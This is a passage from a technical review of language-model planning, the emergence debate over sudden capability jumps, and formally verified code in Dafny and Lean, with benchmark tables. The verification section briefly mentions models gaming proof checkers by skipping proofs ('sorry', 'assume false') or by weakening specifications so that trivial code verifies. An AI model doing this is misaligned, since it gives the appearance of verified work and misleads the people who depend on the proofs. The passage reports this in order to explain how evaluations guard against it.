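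| Problems | One attempt | Model checks its own plans | VAL checks the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, three to five blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, misleading words | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, larger problems | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the instructions. On a separate set of Blocksworld problems, the full instructions raised the model's score from 56% to 80%, while a prompt that only asked for a careful check with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 57.5%. Valmeekam and colleagues had left the form of GPT-4's checks open, which may explain part of their poor result. Newer models may also be better at checking. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from 43% to 64% with the detailed instructions.

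The method suits classical planning because the prompt contains every rule and the model can apply them one at a time. It may not work on tasks without such rules. Models did worse on Natural Plan's trip-planning problems after trying to correct themselves.

### Translating the problem for a planner

A language model can translate a request into PDDL and leave the planning to a conventional planner. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4 in *LLM+P*. GPT-4 read an English description and wrote the PDDL problem file, the planner Fast Downward found a plan, and GPT-4 translated the plan back into English. A human expert supplied the domain file and one worked example of a translation.

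The table shows the percentage of problems for which each method produced a valid plan, whether or not it was the shortest. Each domain had 20 problems.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Barman: mix cocktails | 0 | 100 |
| Blocksworld | 30 | 90 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers: carry objects between rooms | 50 | 100 |
| Storage: move crates into a depot | 25 | 85 |
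| Termes: build structures from blocks | 0 | 20 |
| Tyreworld: change flat tyres | 15 | 90 |
| Average | 17 | 69 |

Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in the translation. In Floortile, for instance, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were next to each other, so the planner could not move the robots between them. Without the worked example, the method solved no problems in any domain. In one attempt without it, on a Blocksworld problem, GPT-4 invented a name for the empty hand and omitted the fact that a block was on the table.

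Liu and colleagues also tried the system on a household robot that had to put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. In GPT-4's own plan, the robot took the bottle to the pantry and then went back for the can, at a total cost of 31. The recycling bin was on the way, and the planner used this to find a plan with a total cost of 22.

The planner's guarantee applies only to the problem in the PDDL file, which may differ from what the user asked for. If GPT-4 leaves out part of the goal, the planner will return a valid plan for the wrong problem. These results show that GPT-4 could usually translate a clear description into PDDL when it had an example to follow, but not that it could plan, because Fast Downward chose every action.

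### The LLM-Modulo proposal

Kambhampati and colleagues think that translation alone wastes much of what a language model knows. It also limits the user to problems that a planner's formal language can express. They propose a system called LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests plans and a group of outside critics decides whether to accept them:

1. A user describes the problem, and the model helps fill in missing details.
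2. The model proposes a plan.
3. The model or another program rewrites the plan in whatever form each critic needs.
4. "Hard" critics check requirements such as preconditions, deadlines and budgets. "Soft" critics, which can be language models, judge matters of style or preference.
5. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
6. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

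People help define the domain rules and the problem details, but they don't correct individual plans, which avoids the Clever Hans effect. The model can also help write the domain rules or the critics' code, subject to human review.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a conventional planner is far more efficient when a problem fits its formal language. Their approach is meant for problems such as planning a space mission, where different specialists each check one aspect of the plan and no single program covers every aspect. Adding a critic for a new requirement is usually easier than building a planner that can handle it.

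The experiment in which GPT-4 corrected its plans with VAL is one of their two case studies. They say it raised Blocksworld performance to 82%, but that figure covers only problems GPT-4 had already failed, so the true overall score would be higher. The other case study used the TravelPlanner benchmark, with critics for the budget and the common-sense rules. With up to ten rounds of criticism, performance rose to about six times the baseline. GPT-3.5 Turbo's baseline was only 0.7%, so a sixfold improvement would have left it at about 4%.

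LLM-Modulo guarantees only that any plan it returns satisfies the hard critics. The plan can still violate a requirement that no critic checks, such as a traveller's unstated need for a wheelchair-accessible room. The system is also not guaranteed to find a plan, because it depends on the model to eventually propose one that passes.

The case for LLM-Modulo rested partly on the claim that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Bohnet and colleagues' results and the planning scores of newer reasoning models have since made that claim outdated. External checkers are still useful, though, because language models cannot guarantee that their plans are valid.

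### Heuristics written by language models

The latest work combines the two approaches by having a language model write a program that guides a conventional planner. Most such planners search through possible sequences of actions, choosing where to look first with a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions a given state is from the goal. In greedy best-first search, the planner always continues from the state with the lowest estimate.

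In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (NeurIPS 2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp asked language models to write a Python heuristic for each of eight domains. The prompt contained the domain, two sample problems and heuristics for two other domains. Each model wrote 25 candidates per domain, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most of 99 training problems.

For Blocksworld, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a heuristic that is simple enough to work out by hand. It adds up a cost for every block that the goal mentions and that is not yet where it belongs:

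- If the hand is holding the block, the cost is 1.
- Otherwise, the cost is 2 × (number of blocks above it + 1), because someone has to lift and put down each of those blocks and then the block itself.

In the earlier problem, C sits on A, B stands on the table, and the goal is A on B and B on C. Block A is in the wrong place with one block above it, which adds 4 to the estimate. Block B is in the wrong place with nothing above it, which adds 2. C adds nothing because the goal doesn't specify what it should stand on. The total is 6, the length of the shortest plan. The next table shows how the estimate changes along that plan and along the tempting wrong route that stacks A on B too early.

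| Step | Correct route | Estimate | Wrong route | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 6 | – | 6 |
| 1 | unstack C from A | 4 | unstack C from A | 4 |
| 2 | put down C | 4 | put down C | 4 |
| 3 | pick up B | 3 | pick up A | 3 |
| 4 | stack B on C | 2 | stack A on B | 4 |
| 5 | pick up A | 1 | – | – |
| 6 | stack A on B | 0 | – | – |

At step 4 the wrong route achieves half of the goal, but its estimate rises because B now has a block on top of it, so the search ranks the correct route higher. The estimate is not always exact. After step 1 it is 4, although five actions remain. A poor estimate can slow the search, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner itself ensures that every action is allowed and that the last state meets the goal.

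The test set had 90 problems per domain, most of them much larger than the training problems. In Blocksworld, the largest training problem had 29 blocks and the largest test problem had 488. Corrêa and colleagues put the new heuristics into Pyperplan, a slow planner written in Python for teaching, and compared them with established heuristics running in both Pyperplan and the much faster Fast Downward.

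| Source of the heuristic | Planner | Solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind search) | Pyperplan | 120 |
| FF, a standard heuristic for any domain | Pyperplan | 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Pyperplan | 283 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pyperplan | 296 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Pyperplan | 305 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |
| Best standard heuristic for any domain | Fast Downward | 324 |
| Best learned heuristic for one domain | Fast Downward | 371 |

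DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved the most problems, even in the slower planner. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote a separate heuristic for each domain, while the standard heuristics have to work in any domain. The learned heuristic is a fairer comparison because it also trains on one domain at a time, and it solved practically the same number of problems as DeepSeek-R1's heuristics. DeepSeek-R1's lead over the best standard heuristic comes entirely from Blocksworld and Spanner. On the other six domains together, DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 237 problems, compared with 250 for the standard heuristic.

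GPT-4's programs had usually failed on Spanner because they assumed that the worker could walk back along the corridor. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic measures distances only in the direction of the links. If the worker has walked past a spanner still needed to tighten a nut, the heuristic adds a million to its estimate, so the search avoids that state. The search solved 70 of the 90 problems with this heuristic, compared with 30 with each standard heuristic.

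DeepSeek-R1 may also do better when it writes a heuristic than when it writes the plans. Its heuristics solved 52% of the 720 problems. In the later study by Corrêa and colleagues, it planned directly and solved 44% of 360 problems from the same eight domains. The comparison is approximate because the problem sets differ. Its 200 heuristics cost about $6 in total, and a planner can use them on any number of new problems without running the model again.

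Researchers have since extended the idea beyond these eight domains. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies it to problems with numerical quantities and reports results comparable to those of leading numeric planners in many cases. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) look for heuristics that work in every domain. *LeanPlan* (2026) adds proofs that a heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, standard search methods can guarantee an optimal plan, not just a valid one. DeepSeek-R1's Blocksworld and Spanner heuristics are not admissible.

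### How much credit belongs to the model?

The answer depends on what the outside program contributed. The 2023 self-checking study also varied how much VAL told GPT-4 about a failed Blocksworld plan:

| What GPT-4 received after a failed plan | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| nothing (one attempt only) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| VAL's verdict that the plan was invalid | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| the verdict and the first error | 43 of 50 (86%) |
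| the verdict and all the errors | 43 of 50 (86%) |

Most of the gain came from telling GPT-4 only whether its plan was valid, not how to fix it. GPT-4 must therefore have been able to write valid plans for many problems that it failed at first. Checking with VAL let it try again and stop once it had a valid plan, much as a perfect set of tests lets a programmer use a model's pass@100 instead of its pass@1. The error reports may have added another 12 points, but with only 50 problems per condition, that difference could be due to chance.

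A checker cannot help a model that never proposes a valid plan. VAL was just as reliable when misleading words replaced the usual names, but GPT-4 corrected only one failure in ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 37% of such problems with VAL and about the same share when it checked its own plans, so better checking would not have helped. In Silver and colleagues' study, using a better model helped more than providing error messages. GPT-4 solved 24% of the problems without debugging, while GPT-3.5 solved 5% with it.

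In LLM+P, the planner did all the planning and GPT-4 did the translating. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote heuristics for a search, both the model and the search contributed to the planning. The search ensured that every plan was valid, and the heuristics raised the number of problems solved from 120 to 373 out of 720.

The strongest evidence for GPT-4's own planning ability comes from the programs it wrote to solve whole domains of problems. Error messages helped it correct these programs and raised its average score from 24% to 62%. The finished programs ran without further help, and the best ones solved every new problem, including some several times larger than any GPT-4 had seen. GPT-4 came up with the method in those programs itself, though it needed a checker to get the details right.

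## Were these abilities new, or a steady improvement that became visible?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well on tests that GPT-3 had almost completely failed. A score can jump like this because a model has gained a new ability, or because a skill that was improving all along has become good enough to affect the score. Researchers debate which explanation is right under the name "emergence".

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a graph of score against model size, the line stays near zero or the level of guessing, then rises steeply. In an arithmetic example from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a model with 6 billion parameters scores 1%, one with 13 billion scores 8%, and one with 175 billion scores 80%. Wei and colleagues concluded that such abilities cannot be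 predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

Their examples include arithmetic and exam questions, but not classical planning or writing programs from a description. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does list specialised coding tasks among emergent abilities, but notes that it is disputed whether such abilities appear suddenly.

The definition of emergence compares models of different scale, so *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) requires a set of models that differ only in size. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't meet this requirement, because OpenAI also changed the training data and methods between them. Even a real jump from one to the next would not show that size alone had produced a new ability.

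### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the reported jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer earns credit only if all L of its parts are right, and the model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then p^L, which stays low until p is high. For a ten-step plan, the formula gives these figures:

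| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

If a task has ten independent steps that must all be correct, raising the accuracy per step from 80% to 95% adds only 1.5 correct steps on average but raises the success rate from about 11% to about 60%.

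Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted, scores jumped as the models got larger. Performance improved steadily when the researchers instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

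Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They found that as small models grew, they assigned more probability to the correct answers even while their scores stayed flat. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, where the answer has only one part. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, since a model gets no credit until it ranks the right option above all the others. When they used a score that gives credit for the probability the model assigns to the right option, the jumps they examined in Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

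HumanEval also gives credit only when a function passes every test. Chen and colleagues measured how Codex performed on longer descriptions by chaining together simple string operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, as the formula predicts for a model that gets each operation right a third to half of the time. Much of what looks like a new ability to follow long instructions could therefore be greater accuracy on each part.

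The formula fits GPT-4's planning less well. If every Blocksworld plan had eight steps, the scores of 6% for ChatGPT and 34% for GPT-4 would imply per-step accuracies of about 71% and 87%, a fairly modest improvement. But the formula also predicts that success falls quickly as plans get longer, and GPT-4 was not reliably better at problems with short solutions. Independent errors therefore don't fully explain its failures, and a steady rise in per-step accuracy may not fully explain its gain over ChatGPT.

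### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The strongest direct evidence that coding improved steadily comes from a forecast. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its pass rate on part of HumanEval from smaller models trained in a similar way, with at most a thousandth of the compute (the amount of computation used in training). The smaller models' results followed a power law:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

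Here C is the compute, α and k are positive constants, and E is the average over a group of problems. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate rises towards 100%.

OpenAI did not publish α or k, so the values here are invented to illustrate the curve. Suppose that k is 0.2 and that a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute has an average −log(pass rate) of 4, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 2%. Each tenfold increase in compute divides this average by about 1.58, so the typical pass rate rises to 8%, then 20%, then 37% at GPT-4's level. A user who tried only the smallest and largest models would see a new ability, although the improvement between them was gradual.

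*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a similar law from the fact that a model's probability of producing a particular program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the loss on each token, which is higher for less probable tokens, falls as a power law, then the logarithm of the whole product follows a power law too. In Schaeffer and colleagues' account, the same multiplication makes scores jump, and taking the logarithm turns it into addition.

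OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The exclusion follows from the formula, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. OpenAI could therefore use only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that such a method cannot forecast performance on tasks that today's models never solve, which are the tasks where a truly new ability would appear. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.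 OpenAI published no comparable forecast for planning.

An ability can be both predictable and new. Parents who track a child's height can predict roughly when the child will first reach a door handle, but the child still couldn't open the door before then. Wei and colleagues' definition combines two claims, that smaller models lack an ability and that nobody could have predicted its arrival. OpenAI's forecast counts against the second claim for most of HumanEval, but it doesn't show that earlier models could write useful programs.

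A smooth measure can also miss what matters to users. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so the rise from 11% to 60% in the ten-step example is a real gain in usefulness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump.

### One attempt or a hundred

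A low score on single attempts can mean that a model cannot solve a problem, or that it can but rarely does. Chen and colleagues' results for Codex models of different sizes separate the two:

| Codex model, parameters | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
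| 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

Both columns rise smoothly with model size. The 300-million-parameter model solved more problems with 100 attempts at each than a model 40 times its size solved with one. So for many problems, the smaller model could also find a solution, but the larger one succeeded more often.

Older models given ten attempts at each problem roughly matched newer ones given one. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 52.8% of HumanEval problems in ten attempts, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 solved 53.9% in one. Code-davinci-002 solved 68.9% in ten attempts, slightly more than GPT-4's 66.3% in one. The newer models' reliability was still a large practical gain for users who had no tests to identify a correct attempt.

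Repeated attempts can also reveal a skill that looks absent. On the hardest problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems, Codex succeeded in about one attempt in 5,000. It solved 3.2% of these problems when it had 1,000 attempts at each.

### Abrupt learning inside the models

Since 2023, researchers have found jumps in performance that the choice of scoring method does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models' exam results with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Performance began to rise only after the loss fell below a certain level, even when measured with the continuous scores that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend.

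*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random seed. On some tasks the resulting models fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures, even when performance was measured with a continuous score.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause in Pythia, a family of small open models. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but every model at the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In the run they plotted, the probability of the right answer stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between two saved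 copies of the model.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses at each point. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from a copy of the model saved just after the jump and imposed them on one saved just before it. This closed most of the performance gap between the two copies, which is good evidence that the earlier one had performed worse because it had not yet learned these patterns.

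These tasks are far simpler than programming, but the results can be reconciled with OpenAI's smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that language modelling consists of many small skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. If a benchmark draws on hundreds of these skills and models acquire them at different times, the average score can rise smoothly even though each skill arrives suddenly. This is compatible with OpenAI's observation that performance on a single HumanEval problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, while the average over a group of problems follows the power law.

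The dispute has narrowed but not ended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of scoring method explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps in ability are. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an early signal inside the model to predict when a training run will produce induction heads, attention patterns that help a model continue a repeated sequence. Induction heads are much easier to predict than the arrival of programming or planning abilities.

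### What caused the gains?

For short Python functions, training on code mattered more than size or general knowledge of language. Davinci, with 175 billion parameters, solved no HumanEval problems, while a Codex model with 12 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of code, solved 2%. Chen and colleagues also found that Codex models that started from GPT-3 models learned faster than those trained on code from scratch but ended up no better. Among models trained on code, the larger ones did better.

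Zheng and colleagues' scores for related OpenAI models help separate the later changes. The table shows the change in percentage points at each step.

| From → to | What OpenAI changed | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, 100 attempts | MBPP, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci → text-davinci-001 | instruction tuning | +0.6 | – | +7.3 |
| davinci → code-davinci-002 | new base model, trained on text and code | +24.2 | – | +62.7 |
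| code-davinci-002 → text-davinci-002 | instruction tuning | +5.1 | −2.5 | +2.9 |
| text-davinci-002 → text-davinci-003 | human feedback (RLHF) | +28.3 | +0.6 | +6.8 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 → gpt-4-0314 | undisclosed | +12.4 | +4.2 | +3.2 |

Instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example answers to requests) did little to raise HumanEval scores when the base model had not been trained for programming. The new base model brought the largest gain on MBPP, while RLHF brought the largest on HumanEval, though almost only when the model had one attempt per problem. Part of RLHF's gain may simply reflect a better understanding of the request, because the HumanEval prompt contained no worked example. On MBPP, where the prompt had three, RLHF added only 6.8 points.

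Zheng and colleagues suggest that code also improved the models' general reasoning. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 12.1 for davinci to 60.2 for code-davinci-002. But code-davinci-002 was an entirely new model, and OpenAI may have changed its other training data or trained it for longer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of code. Wei and colleagues had the same problem with Google's PaLM. Its 62-billion-parameter version did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks that the much larger GPT-3 failed. They list better data, including more code, as a possible reason, but testing every difference between the models would have been too expensive.

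Planning improved at a different stage. RLHF may have added about two points on Blocksworld, but the large gain came with GPT-4, and its cause is unknown because OpenAI has kept details of the model secret. Even the forecast graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. To identify the cause, outsiders would need versions of GPT-4 that differ in only one respect, such as the same model trained without code, and OpenAI has released none.

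### In what sense were the skills absent?

"Absent" can mean that earlier models scored near zero on a test, succeeded too rarely to be useful, or could not solve such problems with any prompt or any number of attempts.

For code, the near-zero meaning fits GPT-3 on HumanEval but not programming in general, because davinci could solve a few of the easier MBPP problems. Compared with Codex, GPT-3.5's skill was not new in any of these senses, and GPT-4 mainly raised the success rate. The strongest meaning comes closest to fitting OpenAI's smaller GPT models without code training, which failed HumanEval even with 100 attempts per problem. Training on code was enough to change that, so they had lacked suitable training rather than size.

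For planning, "too rare to be useful" fits best, because davinci and the GPT-3.5 models each solved less than a tenth of the Blocksworld problems. The strongest meaning is hard to defend, because fine-tuning raised davinci's score to 20%. Fine-tuning may teach a model a skill or expose one it already had. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Snell and colleagues showing that fine-tuning can unlock abilities that smaller models have but cannot otherwise use.

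In familiar domains, GPT-4 planned well enough to be useful to someone who could check its plans with a validator, but it solved few problems when the names in them were disguised. In 2023, models still largely lacked the ability to plan from unfamiliar rules, and the first large gains came with reasoning models such as o1.

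## Can the models write code that is proved correct?

Nearly all the coding scores so far come from running programs on a limited number of inputs. Even HumanEval+, with hundreds of tests per problem, leaves out almost every list or string a function might receive. A proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, someone writes a formal specification, which states exactly what a program must do, and then proves that the program meets it. Software checks the proof.

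Programmers seldom prove their code correct because it takes so much work. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of more than 20 person-years for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. Language models could reduce this work, and their unreliability matters less here than elsewhere because the checking software rejects faulty proofs.

### A small program and its proof

The method below returns the largest number in an array. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and adapts an example that finds the smallest number from *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024).

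```
method FindLargest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  for i := 1 to a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which the input must meet. It excludes empty arrays because they have no largest element. The "ensures" lines are postconditions, which must hold when the method finishes. Here, no element may be larger than m, and m must be one of the elements.

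The loop may run any number of times, so nobody can check each pass separately. A loop invariant gets round this. It is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass, in this case that m is the largest of the first i elements. The proof has three parts:

1. Before the loop, i is 1 and m is a[0], which is certainly the largest of the first one element.
2. Suppose that m is the largest of the first i elements. If the next element is no bigger, m stays as it is and is still the largest. If the next element is bigger, it becomes m. Either way the invariant holds for i + 1.
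3. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the array, so the invariant now describes the whole array and gives both postconditions.

In general, let P be what holds just before a loop, B the condition for continuing, S the loop body and Q the goal. An invariant I proves the goal if

P ⇒ I,  {I ∧ B} S {I},  and  I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q,

where the middle condition means that if I and B hold before S runs, I holds afterwards.

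### Proving too little

Without the second "ensures" line, the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. If the line `m := m + 1` is then added after the loop, the method returns 9 for the array 3, 8, 5. Dafny still correctly accepts the method, because 9 is at least as large as every element. A single ordinary test would have exposed the mistake.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, define two ways in which a postcondition can go wrong. Let P be the correct precondition, Q the correct postcondition and Q′ the one under examination, for an input x and an output y:

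- Q′ is sound if P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y), so it accepts only right answers.
- Q′ is complete if P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y), so it accepts every right answer.

The shortened specification is complete because it accepts 8, but it is not sound because it also accepts 9, 10 and every larger number. A postcondition requiring that "m is the first element" would be neither complete nor sound.

### How the checkers work

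Dafny turns the program and its annotations into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that tries to prove such formulas automatically. If Z3 succeeds, Dafny accepts the method. If Dafny rejects it, the code or the specification may be wrong, or both may be right and Z3 may have failed to find the proof. In that last case the programmer has to add hints, such as a loop invariant or an intermediate assertion. Verus does similar work for programs in Rust, a language for systems software, where the proof must also show that no number overflows the space allotted to it.

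Lean, a proof assistant, leaves more of the proof to its user than Z3 does. The user writes out the steps or runs small automatic procedures called tactics. Lean checks every step and shows what remains to be proved, so after a failure it gives a person or a language model better information than Z3 usually does.

All these systems let users skip parts of a proof. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and in Dafny a programmer can write "assume false", which makes anything after it provable. A model can also make its task trivial by weakening the postconditions. Researchers therefore reject answers that skip proofs in these ways and don't let the model change any specification it was given.

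### GPT-4 writes Dafny

Misu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write Dafny methods for 178 short tasks from MBPP, a collection of beginners' Python problems. They left GPT-3.5 out of this test after a pilot study with 50 problems, in which it produced only five solutions with valid syntax, while GPT-4 produced 16 that Dafny verified.

The researchers tried three prompts, with up to five attempts per problem. The first contained only the problem description. The second added the method's name, inputs and outputs, and three test cases. For the third, GPT-4 drafted a specification, software used the draft to find five similar solved problems, and GPT-4 then wrote the method with those as worked examples. Two of the researchers read every verified method and judged whether its postconditions captured the task.

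| Prompt | Dafny verified | Verified, with any postcondition | Verified, with a strong postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 104 (58%) | 56 | 34 (19%) |
| Description, signature and tests | 95 (53%) | 30 | 18 (10%) |
| Five similar worked examples | 114 (64%) | 114 | 103 (58%) |

The worked examples in the third prompt tripled the number of methods that were verified in a useful sense. The gain looks small if we count every method Dafny verified, because nearly half of those verified with the plain prompt had no postcondition, so Dafny didn't have to prove that they did what they were meant to do.

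Some of the remaining failures were weak specifications of the kind described above. When asked to interleave three sequences, GPT-4 specified only that the result be three times as long as each of them, and not what order its elements should be in. In eight cases with the best prompt, GPT-4 wrote a program that did something other than what the task required, and proved that program correct.

Unfamiliarity with Dafny explains some of the remaining failures. With the plain prompt, 51 of the 73 methods that failed verification did not parse. With worked examples, parsing errors fell to 16 of the 61 failures, and broken loop invariants became the most common fault. Dafny code is scarce online, and the researchers needed about 220 hours to write the 50 verified examples they drew on.

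### Filling in the missing hints

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could find proofs, but not whether they could write specifications, which is a separate skill. The benchmark contains 782 verified Dafny programs, mostly from GitHub, with their assertions and loop invariants deleted. The model had to put back enough hints for Dafny to verify the program, and could not change the preconditions or postconditions. It had up to ten attempts and received Dafny's error message after each failure.

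| Model | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| none (Dafny alone) | 26.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% |

The first row shows that over a quarter of the programs needed no hints. If the models broke none of those, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 23% of the programs that did need hints and GPT-4 Turbo about 45%, a wider gap than in the raw scores. The best models had a success rate of about 54% on the first attempt and improved little after the fifth. Loughridge and colleagues suspect that the models made poor use of the error messages. The programs were also public, so some of the deleted hints may have been in the training data.

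### Searching for loop invariants

Two studies from 2023 tested only the hardest kind of hint, the loop invariant. *Ranking LLM-Generated Loop Invariants for Program Verification* (Chakraborty, Lahiri and colleagues, 2023) gave each model up to ten minutes per problem to propose invariants, while Z3 checked them. Of 541 problems, gpt-3.5-turbo solved 250 and GPT-4 solved 188. These totals don't show that the older model was better, because OpenAI's usage limits allowed GPT-4 only about a tenth as many attempts. GPT-4 needed far fewer attempts on the problems it solved, with its first correct invariant at a median position of 9th, compared with 62nd for gpt-3.5-turbo.

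*Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023) used 469 C programs with one loop each and gave every model 15 attempts. A simple example starts with x = n and y = 0 and moves one unit at a time from x to y while x is above zero. The goal is to prove that y ends up equal to n. The natural invariant is x + y = n, but for ordinary integers the proof also needs x ≥ 0, so that x must be exactly zero when the loop stops.

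GPT-4 often found such pieces but did not combine the right ones. Kamath and colleagues therefore pooled the pieces from all 15 answers and used a procedure called Houdini, which repeatedly discards the pieces the checker cannot confirm and then tests whether the rest prove the goal.

| Method | Programs proved, out of 469 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 237 |
| GPT-4, prompt with advice on invariants | 293 |
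| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with advice and Houdini | 370 |
| GPT-4, with advice and Houdini | 383 |
| GPT-4, with advice, Houdini and repair of failed invariants | 398 |
| Ultimate Automizer, a conventional verifier | 430 |

With Houdini, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost caught up with GPT-4, much as repeated attempts had narrowed the gaps between models on HumanEval. The conventional verifier still did best, although GPT-4 proved 31 programs that the verifier could not, including a version of the x and y example. GPT-4 most often had difficulty with loops that change behaviour partway through, which need an invariant of the form "either this or that".

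An invariant can be true but useless for a proof. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program in which x must never equal 700. The invariant "x is positive" is correct but doesn't rule out 700, whereas "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" does, because 700 is divisible by 7. In a test on 866 longer C programs, GPT-5.2 proposed an invariant that the verifier confirmed for 710. Its suggestions let Ultimate Automizer solve 21 more programs than it solved alone with a limit of 60 seconds, but only one more with 500 seconds. On this kind of problem, even a recent model mostly helps the conventional tool finish sooner.

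### Proofs since 2024

DafnyBench is now close to solved. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 with the original prompts, and at least one of the models tested solved about 96% of the programs. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that the tasks and scoring had not changed, so the gain reflects better models.

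Bursuc and colleagues use the term "vericoding" for a harder task, in which the model receives a formal specification and must write both the program and the proof. They collected 12,504 specifications and gave each of nine models five attempts on most of the tasks they tested.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
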